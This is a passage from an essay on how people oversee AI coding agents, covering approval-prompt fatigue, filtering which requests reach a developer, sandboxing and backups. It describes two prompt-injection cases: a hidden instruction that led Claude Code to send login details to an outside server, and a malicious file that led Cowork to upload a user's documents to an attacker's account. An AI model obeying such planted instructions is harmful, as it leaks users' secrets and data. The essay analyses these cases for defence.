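All these methods depend partly on people reading prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Yan's experiment found little evidence of this over a short session. When the AI model chose what to ask, seven of the ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, yet participants approved those actions slightly more often than people who saw all 18 prompts. A developer who sees five prompts a day instead of 200 might behave differently.

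Even if people read more carefully when they see fewer requests, the tool still has to choose the right ones to show them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A developer who sees all 1,000 catches 15 percent of the dangerous ones, while a developer who sees only 100 catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones among those 100.

| Requests shown | Dangerous requests shown | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests that go ahead |
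|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 chosen at random | 1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 100 chosen by a good filter | 8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

If the requests shown to the developer are chosen at random, the developer reads them four times as well but catches fewer dangerous ones than when reviewing every request, because nine of the ten never appear. With a good filter, the developer catches three times as many as when reviewing every request, but two dangerous requests go ahead unseen. If the developer's attention didn't improve, even the good filter would slightly reduce the number caught, from 1.5 to 1.2.

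A filter that automatically blocks dangerous requests avoids some of this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's answer. A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do, so many of the actions the developer doesn't see matter less.

### Removing the need for a continuous watch

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for limiting what an agent can do instead of relying on people to watch it. The risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it can cause. A firm boundary limits the damage even if the person answering the agent's prompts doesn't notice the failure.

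One of the company's internal exercises supports this argument. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send secret login details to an outside server. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, checking the agent's actions against the user's request would not have revealed a problem. Blocking the connection or denying the agent access to the login details would still have prevented the leak.

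Boundaries fail too. In another case, Anthropic's Cowork product allowed connections only to approved servers, including Anthropic's own, but a malicious file caused the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's server. The isolation also kept customers' security software from monitoring the agent, which could make failures inside it harder to detect.

If nobody watches continuously, other parts of the system have to catch the failures. A car has to detect hazards, detect when it can't continue, and stop safely without waiting for a person. Independent emergency braking can compensate for some of the driving system's mistakes, as Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest. At Level 3 the car can ask the driver to take over, but this works only if it detects the problem early enough for a sleepy driver to respond.

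When a coding agent makes a mistake, backups can restore deleted files, and a gradual release can limit a faulty change to a few customers. Catching silent defects requires tests written independently of the agent, and monitoring that compares actual results with expected ones, for example by checking that refunds match the accounts. None of these measures can undo the leak of a password, so the agent shouldn't have access to passwords.

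People still have to set the limits, review important plans and investigate what went wrong. They also have to check that the safeguards work, because backups and sandboxes, like the alarms Bainbridge discussed, can fail without anyone noticing. But they can schedule that work, for example by restoring a backup or attacking their own sandbox on a morning when somebody is rested and expects to find a fault.
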